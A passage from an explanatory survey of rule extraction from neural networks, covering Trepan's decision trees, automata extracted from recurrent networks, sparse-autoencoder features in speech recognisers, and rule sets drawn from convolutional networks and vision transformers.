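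The fidelity figures also need a baseline, because two accurate models agree much of the time even if neither imitates the other. On the voting data, the network was wrong in 7.8 percent of cases and C4.5, which was trained without the network's answers, in 10.3 percent. Even if they never erred on the same case, they would agree on 81.9 percent. Trepan's 96.8 percent is well above that, but the improvement is smaller than it would be over the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

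### What extra fidelity costs

The 1996 paper used a simpler search than the thesis and smaller limits, with 15 internal nodes and at least 1,000 inputs per test. On promoters, the thesis version raised fidelity from 85.7 to 89.1 percent, but the number of conditions rose from 23.8 to 105.5 and accuracy stayed at about 87.5 percent. On protein-coding DNA, fidelity rose from 92.4 to 94.1 percent and the trees became more accurate, while the number of conditions roughly doubled.

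Counting nodes can make such trees look simpler than they are. One of the protein-coding trees has only two tests, both based on the presence or absence of codons, which are three-letter DNA sequences. One test requires at least 11 of 13 conditions to hold, including the absence of all three codons that end a protein, which makes biological sense. The other requires at least 14 of 28 conditions, and a biologist would probably learn little from it.

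Adding nodes doesn't always improve fidelity, either. Fidelity kept rising on the word-stress task as the trees grew, but it hardly improved on promoters and telephone faults. Craven attributes the promoter result to the networks giving significant weight to many of the 57 positions in the DNA sequence. A tree needs many tests to approximate a sum of many unequal weights.

### A network that predicted exchange rates

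Craven trained the networks himself in most of these experiments. A stronger test came when Andreas Weigend suggested that Craven try Trepan on a network that Weigend and colleagues had trained to predict the exchange rate between the US dollar and the German mark. They had not planned to extract rules from it. As far as Craven knew, this network and an elevator controller were the first independently developed networks anyone had applied rule extraction to.

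The data ran from January 1985 to January 1994. Each day had 69 features, 12 from the exchange rate's own history and the rest from sources such as interest rates, stock indices and currency futures. The network had 15 hidden units and three outputs. Trepan's tree described only whether one of these outputs, the predicted change in the next day's price, was up or down.

Weigend and colleagues used a method called clearning, which combines learning with cleaning. For each training example it lowers

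C = ½η(y − yᵈ)² + ½κ(x − xᵈ)²

The first term is the usual squared error between the output y and its target yᵈ. Training can also adjust the input x, because the records are assumed to be noisy, and the second term penalizes moving x away from its recorded value xᵈ. η sets the rate of learning and κ the rate of cleaning. Rounds of training alternated with weight pruning until the network used only 20 of the 69 features. These steps were meant to improve prediction, so they still count as ordinary training, but a network with fewer inputs is probably easier to describe. Craven therefore gave the direct tree learners the same 20 features as well.

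These are the results on the last 216 days, which nobody had used in training:

| Method | Accuracy | Internal nodes | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction as yesterday | 52.8% | – | – |
| C4.5 | 52.8% | 103 | 103 |
| C4.5, 20 features | 54.6% | 53 | 53 |
| Direct m-of-n trees | 59.3% | 78 | 303 |
| Direct m-of-n trees, 20 features | 57.4% | 103 | 358 |
| Trepan | 60.6% | 5 | 14 |
| Network | 61.6% | – | – |

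Trepan's tree was right on 131 of the 216 days and the network on 133. None of the differences in accuracy was significant at the 5 percent level, and even the network's lead over the "same as yesterday" rule had a p-value of 0.07. *Understanding Time-Series Networks*, a later article on the same case, reports that directly learned trees did not match the accuracy of Trepan's. The evidence for that is weak with so few days, but the difference in size between the trees is much clearer.

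The tree's fidelity was only about 80 percent, and its first test alone achieved nearly that. The remaining 20 percent may not matter much, because the network did little better than chance on the roughly 43 days when it and the tree disagreed. Exactly one of them was right on each of those days, and the network was right on only two more days than the tree overall.

Craven's explanation is that most of the network's predictions were close to zero, so tiny changes in the inputs could turn "up" into "down", and no small tree can follow all those reversals. The tree did better where the network predicted a large move. In simulated trading over the 216 days, its profits closely followed the network's, while the best directly learned tree earned about ten percentage points less. A single fidelity figure doesn't show this difference, because it counts a disagreement over a negligible change the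 same as one over a large move.

The tree is small, but a trader might still find it hard to follow. Its first test checks whether at least five of ten conditions hold, one of which is that the dollar–yen rate measured against yen futures is below 0.39. Two of the ten apply different thresholds to the same Swiss franc indicator, so a low value counts twice.

### When queries look like nothing in the real data

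Craven tested the parts of Trepan by removing or replacing them one at a time. On most tasks, trees with m-of-n tests were more faithful than trees with the same number of nodes but only one feature per test. Growing the best node first gave finer control over tree size than growing the tree level by level, but made no real difference to fidelity. Trepan also re-estimates its input model at individual nodes to capture some of the dependence between features, but this made no visible difference.

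The queries mattered more. When Trepan used only the training examples, fidelity fell on heart disease, word stress and promoters. Fidelity changed little on protein-coding DNA, probably because Trepan needed no queries to choose the tree's first test there. Each of those training sets had about 15,000 examples, more than the 10,000 that Trepan required.

Fidelity also depended on how Trepan drew its queries. When it chose values uniformly, regardless of how often they occur, fidelity dropped on three tasks, most of all on telephone faults, and the tree used its tests on regions where real cases are rare.

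On the telephone-fault task, even the normal version of Trepan had lower fidelity with queries (89.3 percent) than without them (over 95 percent). Many features in this task depend on one another, but Trepan drew each feature's value separately, so many of its queries probably described telephone lines that could not exist.

Suppose two yes-or-no features always agree in real data, and each is true half the time. If Trepan draws them independently, half of the queries contain an impossible combination. With ten such pairs, only one query in 1,024 is realistic, or about ten in a sample of 10,000. Training did not teach the network to answer the others sensibly, but Trepan still treats those answers as correct and chooses tests to fit them. In the telephone task, queries made up at least three-quarters of the sample even at the first test, because there were only about 2,400 training examples.

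Unrealistic queries suit some purposes but not others. Craven accepted that uniform sampling is reasonable for someone who wants a description that is equally faithful across all possible inputs, as an engineer worried about strange inputs may. Realistic queries are better for someone who wants to know how the network handles ordinary cases.

The simplest remedy is to use real unlabelled inputs, such as DNA sequences or a robot's stored sensor readings, and have the network label them. Where real inputs are scarce, Craven suggested generating inputs with a simulator or a Bayesian network, a model that represents how features depend on one another. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), Bastani, Kim and Bastani similarly fit a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the training inputs and draw their queries from it. The mixture can capture some of the dependence between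 features.

Random queries also make the trees unstable. In the worked example, x₂, x₃ and "not x₅" all have a gain of 0.19, so chance decides which one has the highest gain in a sample. Trepan's m-of-n search finds the same test whichever one it is. But a program that tests one feature at a time would produce trees that start with different features and look quite different, even though they all describe the same network. Someone who sees only one of these trees could conclude that its first feature is the most important.

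More queries can help identify the best test if it is even slightly better than the others, but they can't break an exact tie. In *Approximation Trees* (2018), Yichen Zhou, Zhengze Zhou and Giles Hooker use statistical tests to decide how many queries to make at each split so that a repeat of the procedure would probably choose the same split. Being able to make more queries is an advantage of learning from a network, since a program that learns from a fixed data set can't get more examples.

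### Can people read the trees?

Craven measured readability by counting nodes and conditions. Later researchers tested how well people could read the trees. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016), Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues gave 69 people 98 questions about trees with 3 to 11 leaves. The participants had to classify a case, explain a classification, check whether a tree agreed with a stated fact, and find unusual cases. They also rated the trees.

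The number of leaves had a correlation of 0.97 with the average rating, so Craven's habit of counting is reasonable for small trees. The depth of the tree had a correlation of only 0.57. But the participants' performance depended most on how far down the tree they had to read to answer a question. In the classification task, deeper questions took significantly longer in 13 of 18 comparisons, though people did not make more mistakes. A large tree can therefore be easy to use if most cases end near the top.

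On the hardest task, finding unusual cases, data-mining experts were right 89 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for students. Participants also found trees with meaningful feature names much easier to understand than the same trees with random names.

The exchange-rate tree has six leaves, which is within the range that Piltaver and colleagues tested, but a tree at Craven's limit of 31 internal nodes has 32 leaves, far outside that range. The trees in the survey also tested only one feature at a time, so the results don't show how well people understand tests such as "at least 5 of 10". If a tree's fidelity is low, a participant can answer every question about it correctly without learning anything true about the network.

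A tree may not be the best format. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), by Huysmans and colleagues, compares decision tables, binary trees, if-then rules and rules with slanted conditions. A decision table lists the possible combinations of conditions so that exactly one entry applies to each case. According to Piltaver and colleagues, the participants were business students with no experience of the formats. They answered faster, more accurately and more confidently with decision tables, and most preferred them.

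Extracted rules can be redrawn as decision tables. Mues, Huysmans and colleagues (2004) did this for credit scoring in *Comprehensible Credit-Scoring Knowledge Visualization Using Decision Tables and Diagrams*, and proposed decision diagrams as a more concise alternative. But long m-of-n tests don't fit into a table. The "at least 14 of 28" test from the protein-coding tree would take 40,116,600 conjunctive rules to write out.

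## Speech: rules over letters, sounds and sequences

Trepan's tree for English word stress is easier to check than its trees for DNA or exchange rates, because any English speaker can try it on a word. Craven extracted such trees from networks he had trained on part of the NETtalk task, which is to predict how a letter is pronounced from the seven-letter window around it. He left out the phonemes because their usual coding, with 21 output units for 54 possible answers, is awkward for decision trees. The remaining task, predicting stress, had five possible answers and 5,438 examples from the 1,000 most common English words. Vowels generally have primary, secondary or no stress, while consonants are generally marked "left" or "right" according to which side the main vowel of their syllable is on.

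The extracted trees gave the same answer as the networks in 91.0 percent of test cases. These are the averages for accuracy and size:

| Method | Accuracy | Internal nodes | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 87.2% | – | – |
| Direct m-of-n trees | 85.3% | 137.0 | 258.0 |
| Trepan | 83.9% | 26.2 | 68.8 |
| C4.5 | 80.9% | 87.8 | 87.8 |

Trepan's tree was smaller and more accurate than C4.5's, but a program that learned m-of-n trees directly from the data was more accurate than Trepan by a statistically significant margin. Craven attributes this to the limit of 31 internal nodes on Trepan's trees, since the direct trees grew to more than four times that size. Larger Trepan trees would probably have come closer to the network's accuracy of 87.2 percent. But someone who only wants accurate rules for English stress has little reason to train a network first, since the direct trees were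 within two percentage points of the network's accuracy.

### Part of the tree

Craven's thesis shows a typical tree with 24 internal nodes. The letters in the window are p1 to p7, with p4 in the middle, and a dash marks a position with no letter. The branch below applies when p4 is a, e, i, o or u but is not the last letter of the word, and the letter before it is not a, e, i or o.

- If p1 or p2 is a dash, p4 is one of the first three letters of the word.
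  - If another letter comes before p4, the answer is primary stress.
  - If p4 is the first letter, the answer is primary stress when p6 is c, d, l, m or t, or when p7 is o, n or a dash. Otherwise it is no stress.
- If neither is a dash, p4 comes later in the word.
  - If p6 is a, g, n or a dash, the answer is no stress.
  - Otherwise, if p3 is u, the answer is "left".
  - Otherwise, the answer is primary stress if p2 is s, and no stress if it is not.

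The tree correctly gives primary stress to the first "e" in "letter", because the vowel is near the start and follows a consonant. It correctly gives no stress to the "a" in "about", because the "a" is the first letter, p6 is "o" and p7 is "u". But it wrongly gives primary stress to the "e" in "begin", because it has no way to tell that "be-" is an unstressed prefix.

Reading the tree reveals two other faults. None of its 25 leaves is labelled "secondary stress", so the tree gets every vowel with that stress wrong. The test "p1 or p2 is a dash" also has no need to check p2, because if p2 is a dash, no letter can come before it and p1 must be a dash too. Trepan may have included the check because some of its queries have a letter in p1 and a dash in p2, which no real word can produce.

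### What recognising speech adds

NETtalk turns text into pronunciation. Speech recognition turns sound into text, and its inputs are much harder to use in rules. The time-delay network that distinguished "b", "d" and "g" received 240 numbers, one for each frequency band in each frame. A rule such as "if band 7 exceeds 0.6 in frame 4" would mean little to a phonetician, and it could fail if the speaker started one frame later.

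A useful rule for recognition therefore needs a vocabulary of sounds, so that its conditions can include features such as a rising formant. It also needs some form of memory, because the evidence for a word arrives over time and words vary in length. In the stress task, the letters are the vocabulary, and a fixed window of seven letters provides all the context.

Researchers have made more progress with memory by extracting finite automata from recurrent networks. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and reads a sequence one symbol at a time. For each state and next symbol, a rule gives the next state. Each state is labelled "accept" or "reject", and the automaton's answer is the label of the state it ends in. A recurrent network works similarly, but its state is a list of activations that can vary continuously.

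### Dividing up the network's states

If similar sequences leave a recurrent network with similar activations, a region of activations can stand for one state of an automaton. Giles and colleagues used this idea in 1992, and Omlin and Giles used it in 1996.

1. Divide the range of each state unit into q equal intervals, starting with q = 2. With s units, this makes qˢ cells.
2. Start from the cell that contains the network's initial activations. Give the network each possible symbol and note which cell the new activations fall into.
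3. Do the same from every new cell, letting the first activations that reached it represent the whole cell. Stop when no new cells appear.
4. Label each cell "accept" or "reject" according to the network's answer for those first activations.
5. Compare the automaton with the training set. If it gives wrong answers, increase q and start again.

Suppose a network with a single state unit accepts any string of 0s and 1s unless it contains three 0s in a row. The unit's activation is 0.1 at the start and after a 1, 0.4 after one 0, and 0.7 after two. After three 0s in a row, it rises to 0.95 and stays there.

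With q = 2, the values 0.1 and 0.4 fall into the same cell. Both symbols lead from 0.1 back to that cell, so the search stops with one state that accepts everything. With q = 3, the values 0.7 and 0.95 share a cell. The search finds three states, but 0.7 arrived first in the shared cell and the network accepts there, so the automaton still accepts 000. With q = 4, all four values are in different cells, and the result is correct:

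| State | 0s in a row so far | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | B | A | accept |
| B | one | C | A | accept |
| C | two | D | A | accept |
| D | three, now or earlier | D | D | reject |

Each row contains two if-then rules, such as "if the state is C and the next symbol is 0, go to D". These eight rules cover strings of any length, which no finite list of rules about fixed positions could do.

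The number of cells grows quickly with the number of state units. When q is 2, the 8 state units in Omlin and Giles's networks give 256 cells, but 50 units would give about 10¹⁵. Other researchers group the activations that the network reaches into k clusters. This avoids empty cells, but they have to choose k before extraction, and too small a value merges states that should be separate.

The basic method doesn't need special training, but most of this early work used second-order networks, which represent automata more easily than the ordinary recurrent networks of the time. Craven notes that Zeng and colleagues, and separately Das and Mozer, did use special training to push the activations into distinct groups. In 1996 he judged that these methods had produced accurate automata for simple languages but had "not yet shown their usefulness for real-world applications".

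### Learning from queries and counterexamples

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav start with very few states and add more only when the network's answers require it. They use L\*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. Like Trepan, L\* makes membership queries, here about single strings. It also makes equivalence queries, in which it proposes a whole automaton and receives either confirmation or a counterexample, a string on which the automaton is wrong.

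For the network above, L\* first tries the empty string, 0 and 1. The network accepts all three, so L\* proposes a single state that accepts everything. The counterexample is 000. In a common version of the algorithm, L\* then uses the endings of the counterexample to tell states apart:

| String so far | Network's answer | With 0 added | With 00 added | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | accept | accept | accept | A |
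| 1 | accept | accept | accept | A |
| 0 | accept | accept | reject | B |
| 00 | accept | reject | reject | C |
| 000 | reject | reject | reject | D |

Strings with the same row of answers share a state, so the empty string and 1 both lead to A. Filling in the transitions in the same way gives the correct four-state automaton.

Running the network on a string answers a membership query, but an equivalence query can't be answered by trying every string. Weiss and colleagues instead compare the proposed automaton with a second, rough one, made by dividing the network's activations into regions. At first, all activations belong to one region. In the example, the empty string and 0 are both in this region, but the proposed automaton puts them in different states, A and B, so one of the two automata must be wrong.

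The ending 00 distinguishes A from B, so the method runs 00 and 000 through the network. The network accepts 00 and rejects 000, as the proposed automaton does. The region was therefore too large, so the method splits it between the activations 0.1 and 0.4. If the network had accepted 000, the method would have returned that string to L\* as a counterexample. The method restarts the comparison after each split and stops when it finds no more conflicts.

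Weiss and colleagues supply one accepted and one rejected string at the start and make the first split much finer than the later ones. Otherwise, the method can stop too early with an automaton that is too small.

Every counterexample is a real disagreement with the network, so the method never adds a state that the network's behavior doesn't justify. But the two automata can agree with each other and still both be wrong about the network. In one experiment, the method accepted a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly.

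### What the automata revealed

Weiss and colleagues tested the method on ordinarily trained GRUs and LSTMs, two widely used kinds of recurrent network. They first tried seven small languages that are standard tests in this field, including the language of strings with no three 0s in a row. The networks had two layers of 100 units each, and the method recovered every language in under two seconds.

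They then trained nine GRU networks on random languages that need ten states and have three symbols. Eight of the nine extracted automata had 10 or 11 states, and the other had 155. On average, the automata agreed with their networks on at least 99.8 percent of random strings, even at a length of 1,000 symbols. Omlin and Giles's method, with q = 2, did not finish on the same networks within 1,000 seconds, and its unfinished automata often had more than 60,000 states.

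These networks were favourable cases because Weiss and colleagues kept only those that got every training example and at least 99.9 percent of a separate set right. When a network has learned something more complicated than the intended language, L\* keeps building larger automata until it runs out of time.

Counterexamples can be useful even when extraction fails. An LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The method never produced a good automaton, and its last proposal had 134 states and was hardly better than chance on the training set. But for someone validating the network, these errors may matter more than the automaton, since the test set had not revealed them.

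Balanced brackets, a language in which every opening bracket needs a matching closing one, show a different limit. No finite automaton can handle unlimited nesting, because it would need a new state for each level, so an extracted automaton can only approximate the language up to some depth. Weiss and colleagues trained two networks on this language, and the automaton extracted from each handled eight levels and agreed with its network on 99.98 percent of the training strings. When they looked for counterexamples by random sampling instead, the automata reached only two or three levels.

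Neither method transfers directly to speech, because both need a small, fixed set of symbols. Even if each of the time-delay network's 16 frequency bands had only two levels, a single frame could take 65,536 forms, and every state of the automaton would need a transition for each one. Someone would first have to translate the sound into a few dozen units such as phonemes, and any error in that translation would carry over into the automaton.

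### Looking for sounds inside recognisers

Recent work on speech networks concentrates on the vocabulary of sounds. Much of it concerns Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of multilingual audio. Whisper is a transformer, and its encoder processes a stretch of sound all at once instead of passing a state from one moment to the next, so it has no obvious counterpart to the states that Weiss and colleagues divided up.

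The simplest way to look for a sound or a category in a network is to train a small classifier, called a probe, on the network's activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that activations in the final encoder layer of speech recognisers distinguish word categories with 85.6 percent accuracy. This shows that the activations contain information about word categories, but not that the recognisers use it.

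Some networks also encode relations between sounds. The main difference between "d" and "t" is that the vocal cords vibrate for "d", and "b" and "p" differ in the same way. *Self-supervised Speech Models Discover Phonological Vector Arithmetic* (2026) reports that the activations for "d", minus those for "t", plus those for "p", approximately equal those for "b". *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026) applies a similar test to three models, wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM. These models learned from audio without transcripts, so they are not speech recognisers themselves, but engineers often build recognisers on top of them.

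In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) looked for individual features in small versions of two speech models, Whisper and HuBERT, after ordinary training. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that reconstruct a model's activations by combining a few features from a large set. They trained one autoencoder for each encoder layer in each model, without changing the models themselves. Each autoencoder had 6,144 features, with about 50 active at a time.

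They labelled a feature with a phoneme if that phoneme was present in more than half of the frames where the feature was active. At least one active feature had the correct label in 92 percent of test frames for Whisper's last layer and 89 percent for HuBERT's. This is a generous measure, because a frame counts as correct even if other active features have the wrong labels. If 20 active features had labels picked at random from 40 phonemes, at least one would be right about 40 percent of the time.

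A single speech sound also involves many features. To erase the spoken letter "A", Aparin and colleagues had to remove 1,152 features, or 19 percent of the total. The other vowels stayed recognisable until more than 27 percent of the features were gone, so the sounds depend on partly separate features. But a rule with over a thousand conditions is no easier to read than the network's weights.

Naming the features is difficult too. Aparin and colleagues used an audio-captioning model to describe them, and it described a feature that responded to the sound "ba" as "a man is speaking". The features also vary from one training run to the next, as NETtalk's hidden units did. When they trained a second autoencoder on HuBERT's last layer from a different random start, about half of the features in one autoencoder had a close match in the other. For the first layer, only 7 percent did.

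### Testing what a recogniser uses

Researchers can find out whether a recogniser uses a feature by changing the feature and observing the output. The recogniser Whisper sometimes detects speech in recordings that contain only noise or music. Aparin and colleagues found the 100 features that best predicted this mistake and shifted their values in the direction that should prevent it. On three sets of recordings without speech, the average rate of false detections fell from 37 to 11 percent, while the word error rate on real speech rose from 5.1 to 5.5 percent. With a shift three times as strong, false detections almost disappeared, but the word error rate rose to 98.4 percent.

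This is good evidence that the features influence whether Whisper detects speech. However, the experiment counted false detections from Whisper's estimate of the probability that a recording contains no speech, not from the text it transcribed. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) also uses sparse autoencoders and activation shifts to detect and reduce these errors.

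*Beyond Transcription* (2025) tests larger parts of Whisper and of Qwen2-Audio, a model that takes both audio and text. It removes components or replaces their activations to see how the output changes. It also sends activations from an intermediate encoder layer straight to the decoder, which writes the text, to see what the model would transcribe at that stage. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, other researchers have injected white noise into the encoder's activations to study how much a recogniser relies on sound and how much on context.

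### Are these findings rules?

A rule has to state a condition on the input and the output that follows from it. The probes and phoneme labels don't do this, because they connect activations to what the speaker said, not to what the recogniser wrote. If Whisper transcribes a spoken "b" as a "p", a feature labelled "b" could be active or inactive without contradicting the 92 percent figure, so that figure doesn't measure fidelity.

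The interventions show only that a change inside the network makes a certain answer more or less likely, not which sounds lead to that answer. An engineer can use the 100 features to reduce false detections without being able to say when Whisper will make one.

None of these studies extracts a rule set or an automaton from a complete speech recogniser, and it is unclear whether anyone has. An automaton could use the phoneme features as symbols, but 50 of the 6,144 features are active in each frame, which allows far too many combinations to treat each one as a symbol. Reducing them to about 40 phonemes would lose information about timing and speaker that the recogniser may use. The automaton would also need enough states to represent sentence context, because "two" and "too" sound the same and only the surrounding words show which to write.

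## Digit and image recognition: rules when the inputs are pixels

Rules about images need a vocabulary of shapes or objects, but a digit network receives only pixels. An extraction method might produce the rule "if pixel (9, 14) is dark, pixel (15, 14) is dark and pixel (12, 9) is light, then the output is '3'". Even if this rule matched the network on every image, a reader would learn almost nothing from it about what distinguishes a 3 from other digits.

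The rule also depends on where the digit is. If the same 3 moves one pixel to the right, each condition applies to a different part of it, and the rule may fail even though the network still gives the right answer. A dark bar 3 pixels wide and 10 high fits into a 28-by-28 image in 26 × 19 = 494 positions. With one rule per position and one condition per pixel, covering this single stroke takes 494 rules and 14,820 conditions.

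Convolutional networks, such as LeCun and colleagues' zip-code reader, avoid this repetition by sharing weights across positions in the image, as the time-delay network does across time. Each shared set of weights, called a filter or kernel, produces a grid of activations called a feature map, whose values are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Bologna and Fossati extracted rules from a convolutional network in 2020, including some about individual input units. According to Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020), in *ERIC*, Bologna and Fossati used those rules only for explanation and not to classify images, because conditions on individual units made them too complex.

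### A tree that looks at the whole image

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, kept pixels as the inputs but replaced tests on single pixels with weighted sums over the whole image. Each inner node i of their tree has a filter wᵢ, with one weight per pixel, and a bias bᵢ. An image x goes right at that node with probability

pᵢ(x) = σ(β(x·wᵢ + bᵢ))

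where σ is the logistic function and a larger β makes the decision sharper. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of reaching its leaf. Each leaf holds a fixed set of probabilities for the ten digits, and the tree answers from the leaf that the image is most likely to reach.

Trepan and C4.5 choose one test at a time, whereas gradient descent can adjust all of a soft tree's filters and leaves together, because a small change in any weight changes the output only slightly. Frosst and Hinton added a penalty to stop nodes from sending nearly every image down the same branch. They trained an ordinary convolutional network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and then trained the tree on a mixture of the true labels and the network's predictions.

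The network got 99.21 percent of the test digits right. A tree of depth 8 trained with the network's predictions got 96.76 percent, and the best such tree trained on the data alone got 94.45 percent. Using the predictions closed about half of the gap between the tree and the network, but the tree still made about four times as many mistakes as the network.

Frosst and Hinton did not report fidelity, but the error rates on MNIST, 3.24 percent for the tree and 0.79 percent for the network, put limits on it. If the two never erred on the same digit, they disagreed on 4.03 percent of cases. If the tree repeated all of the network's mistakes, they disagreed on 2.45 percent. Fidelity was therefore between about 96 and 97.6 percent. It was much lower for recognising capital letters from numerical measurements, where a group of networks was 95.9 percent accurate and the tree trained from it only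 81.0 percent, so they agreed on at most 85.1 percent of cases.

A reader can view each filter as a picture. In a smaller tree of depth 4, one node only separates 3s from 8s, and the picture explains its decision by showing that the filter detects ink in the two places where a 3 is open and an 8 is closed. On the board game Connect 4, the first filter separated positions with pieces at the edges from positions with pieces in the centre, which suggested to Frosst and Hinton that there are two distinct types of game. But a path in the depth-8 tree passes through eight filters, each with 784 weights, and Frosst and Hinton did not test whether people could use the pictures to predict the tree's answers.

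These filters also stay in one place, unlike those of a convolutional network. Suppose a stroke of ten dark pixels lies on weights of 0.5, and the weights in the next column are −0.5. Moving the stroke one pixel into that column changes its contribution from 5 to −5. If nothing else contributes and β is 1, the probability of going right falls from 0.993 to 0.007. The probability would change less with a smoother filter, but nothing in the formula corrects for the shift.

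### Using the network's own filters as conditions

The terms in ERIC's rules come from the convolutional network. Townsend and colleagues tested ERIC on VGG16, which has 13 convolutional layers, the last with 512 filters. They trained the network in the ordinary way to distinguish three kinds of road scene at a time.

1. **Measure each filter's response.** Run the training images through the network and, for each image, add up the absolute values in each filter's feature map.
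2. **Make it true or false.** Call a filter "true" for an image if its total exceeds that filter's average over the training images.
3. **Learn the rules.** Use a program similar to C4.5 to grow a tree that predicts the network's answer from these true-or-false values, and turn each path into a rule.
4. **Name the filters.** Look at the ten training images with the highest totals for a filter and choose a word for what they have in common.

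Adding up the feature map discards position, so a condition can mean "trees somewhere in the picture", and a shift of one pixel has little effect. But the rules cover only the last step, from filter responses to the answer. The 13 layers that turn pixels into filter responses remain unexplained, and classifying a new image with the rules still requires running those layers. Townsend and colleagues also extracted rules for several layers at once, as DeepRED does, but accuracy fell and the number of conditions grew exponentially.

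For desert roads, forest roads and streets, the network was 94.7 percent accurate on test images and the rules 90.3 percent. The 25 rules had a total of 127 conditions on 33 filters. One rule classifies an image as "street" if the "crowd" filter is true and the "grass" filter is false. This works when the only alternatives are deserts and forests, but it would be a poor definition of a street in general. Both the network and the rule classified a forest scene with people and no grass as a street, so the rule also explains the network's mistake. Results on other scenes were worse. For driveways, forest roads and streets, accuracy fell from 90.9 percent for the network to 69.6 percent for the rules.

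### Default rules and automatic names

In *NeSyFOLD*, Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024) changed three of ERIC's steps. They set each filter's threshold to 0.6 times its average response plus 0.7 times the standard deviation. With an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, the threshold is 8.8, so responses of 9 and 30 both count as true and the difference between them is lost.

The rule learner FOLD-SE-M produces general rules with exceptions, such as "it flies if it is a bird, unless it is a penguin". The rules form an ordered list, and the first one that matches gives the answer. This keeps the list short, but a reader has to remember that each rule is used only if no earlier rule matches.

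NeSyFOLD also names filters automatically. For each filter, it takes the ten photographs that activate the filter most, from a set in which people have outlined and labelled every object. It scores each object by how much it overlaps with the active parts of the feature map, then names the filter after the top-scoring object and any others within a margin the user sets. If cabinets score 0.5, doors 0.4 and drawers 0.1, and the margin is 0.1, the filter's name is "cabinets door".

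The table compares ERIC and NeSyFOLD on networks after ordinary training. Its last two columns show NeSyFOLD after extra training that makes the filters sparse.

| Classes | ERIC fidelity | ERIC conditions | NeSyFOLD fidelity | NeSyFOLD conditions | Fidelity with sparse filters | Conditions with sparse filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rooms | 89% | 52 | 93% | 28 | 93% | 12 |
| 3 rooms | 82% | 118 | 85% | 49 | 87% | 16 |
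| 5 rooms | 65% | 171 | 67% | 131 | 70% | 30 |
| 10 rooms | 39% | 208 | 46% | 131 | 49% | 65 |
| 43 traffic signs | 73% | 626 | 75% | 418 | 85% | 99 |

The ERIC figures come from its inventors' papers, so ERIC and NeSyFOLD did not describe exactly the same networks. Both methods get much worse as the number of classes grows. On images of ten kinds of room, the network was 70 percent accurate and NeSyFOLD's rules were 42 percent accurate, and the rules disagreed with the network on more than half of the images. On traffic signs, the network was 98 percent accurate and the rules 75 percent, so the difficulty of the task does not fully explain the decline. Padalkar and colleagues attribute it to turning more filters into true-or-false values, which loses more information.

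Digits gave better results. In an earlier paper, also called *NeSyFOLD*, Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2023) extracted 90 rules with 271 conditions from a VGG16 network trained on MNIST. The rules matched the network on 91 percent of digits and were 91 percent accurate. ERIC's 86 rules had 413 conditions and matched the network on 93 percent of digits. Frosst and Hinton's tree was more accurate than either, although it learned from a different network. The filters in the digit rules are unnamed because the naming method needs labelled objects, and nobody had outlined the loops and strokes of digits.

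### What retraining changes

The sparse filters in the table come from Elite BackProp, a special training method that strengthens a few filters for each class and penalises the rest. Padalkar and colleagues applied it for 50 further passes through the data. Averaged over seven tasks, the number of conditions fell from 120 to 36, while fidelity rose from 78 to 80 percent. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, repeats the claim that the method shortens rule sets without reducing accuracy or fidelity, but both fell by about one or two percentage points on two of the seven tasks. The rules describe the retrained network, and Padalkar and colleagues give only one network accuracy per task, so it is unclear whether retraining raised or lowered the network's accuracy.

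In their 2023 paper, Padalkar and colleagues got some of the same benefit without retraining by grouping filters with similar feature maps and treating each group as a single condition. For two rooms, this cut the number of conditions from 28 to 11, slightly fewer than after retraining. For five rooms, it only cut the number to 83, compared with 30 after retraining. So the original rule sets were long partly because of redundant filters, but grouping doesn't replace retraining on harder tasks.

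Later work by the same group relied more on special training. In *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters* (2025), Padalkar, Lee and colleagues trained filters from the start to be nearly on or off. They reported rule sets 53 percent smaller than before, with accuracy about 3 percentage points below the original network's.

### Vision transformers

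A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. It has no filters that each scan the image for one pattern, so ERIC and NeSyFOLD have no obvious units to use as conditions.

Padalkar and Gupta (2025), in *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, solved this by replacing the network's final layer with 128 new units and training the network with three loss terms. One makes images of the same class produce similar activations, another pushes activations towards 0 or 1, and the third keeps most activations at 0. FOLD-SE-M then learns rules over the rounded activations.

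The resulting rules averaged 98 percent accuracy over seven tasks, compared with 93 percent for an ordinary vision transformer. On a task with ten kinds of room, ten rules reached 94 percent and the ordinary transformer only 76 percent. The classifier is impressive, but its rules explain less than one might expect from its accuracy. There is about one rule per class, often with a single condition, because training encouraged each unit to respond mainly to one class. A rule like "bedroom if unit 106 is on" doesn't explain how unit 106 recognizes a bedroom, which is nearly all of the task. The rules also don't explain how the ordinary transformer works.

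*VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) extracts rules from convolutional networks and transformers already trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object. The last layer of these networks scores each class by adding up weighted features. VisionLogic ranks the features by how much they contribute to the winning class, then adds them one at a time until that class has the highest score. For example, if the winning class is "fox", and the first feature adds 4 to "fox" and 5 to "church" while the second adds 3 to "fox" and nothing to "church", two features are enough, because "fox" then leads 7 to 5. The median number of features needed was three for a standard vision transformer and one for ResNet-50, a convolutional network.

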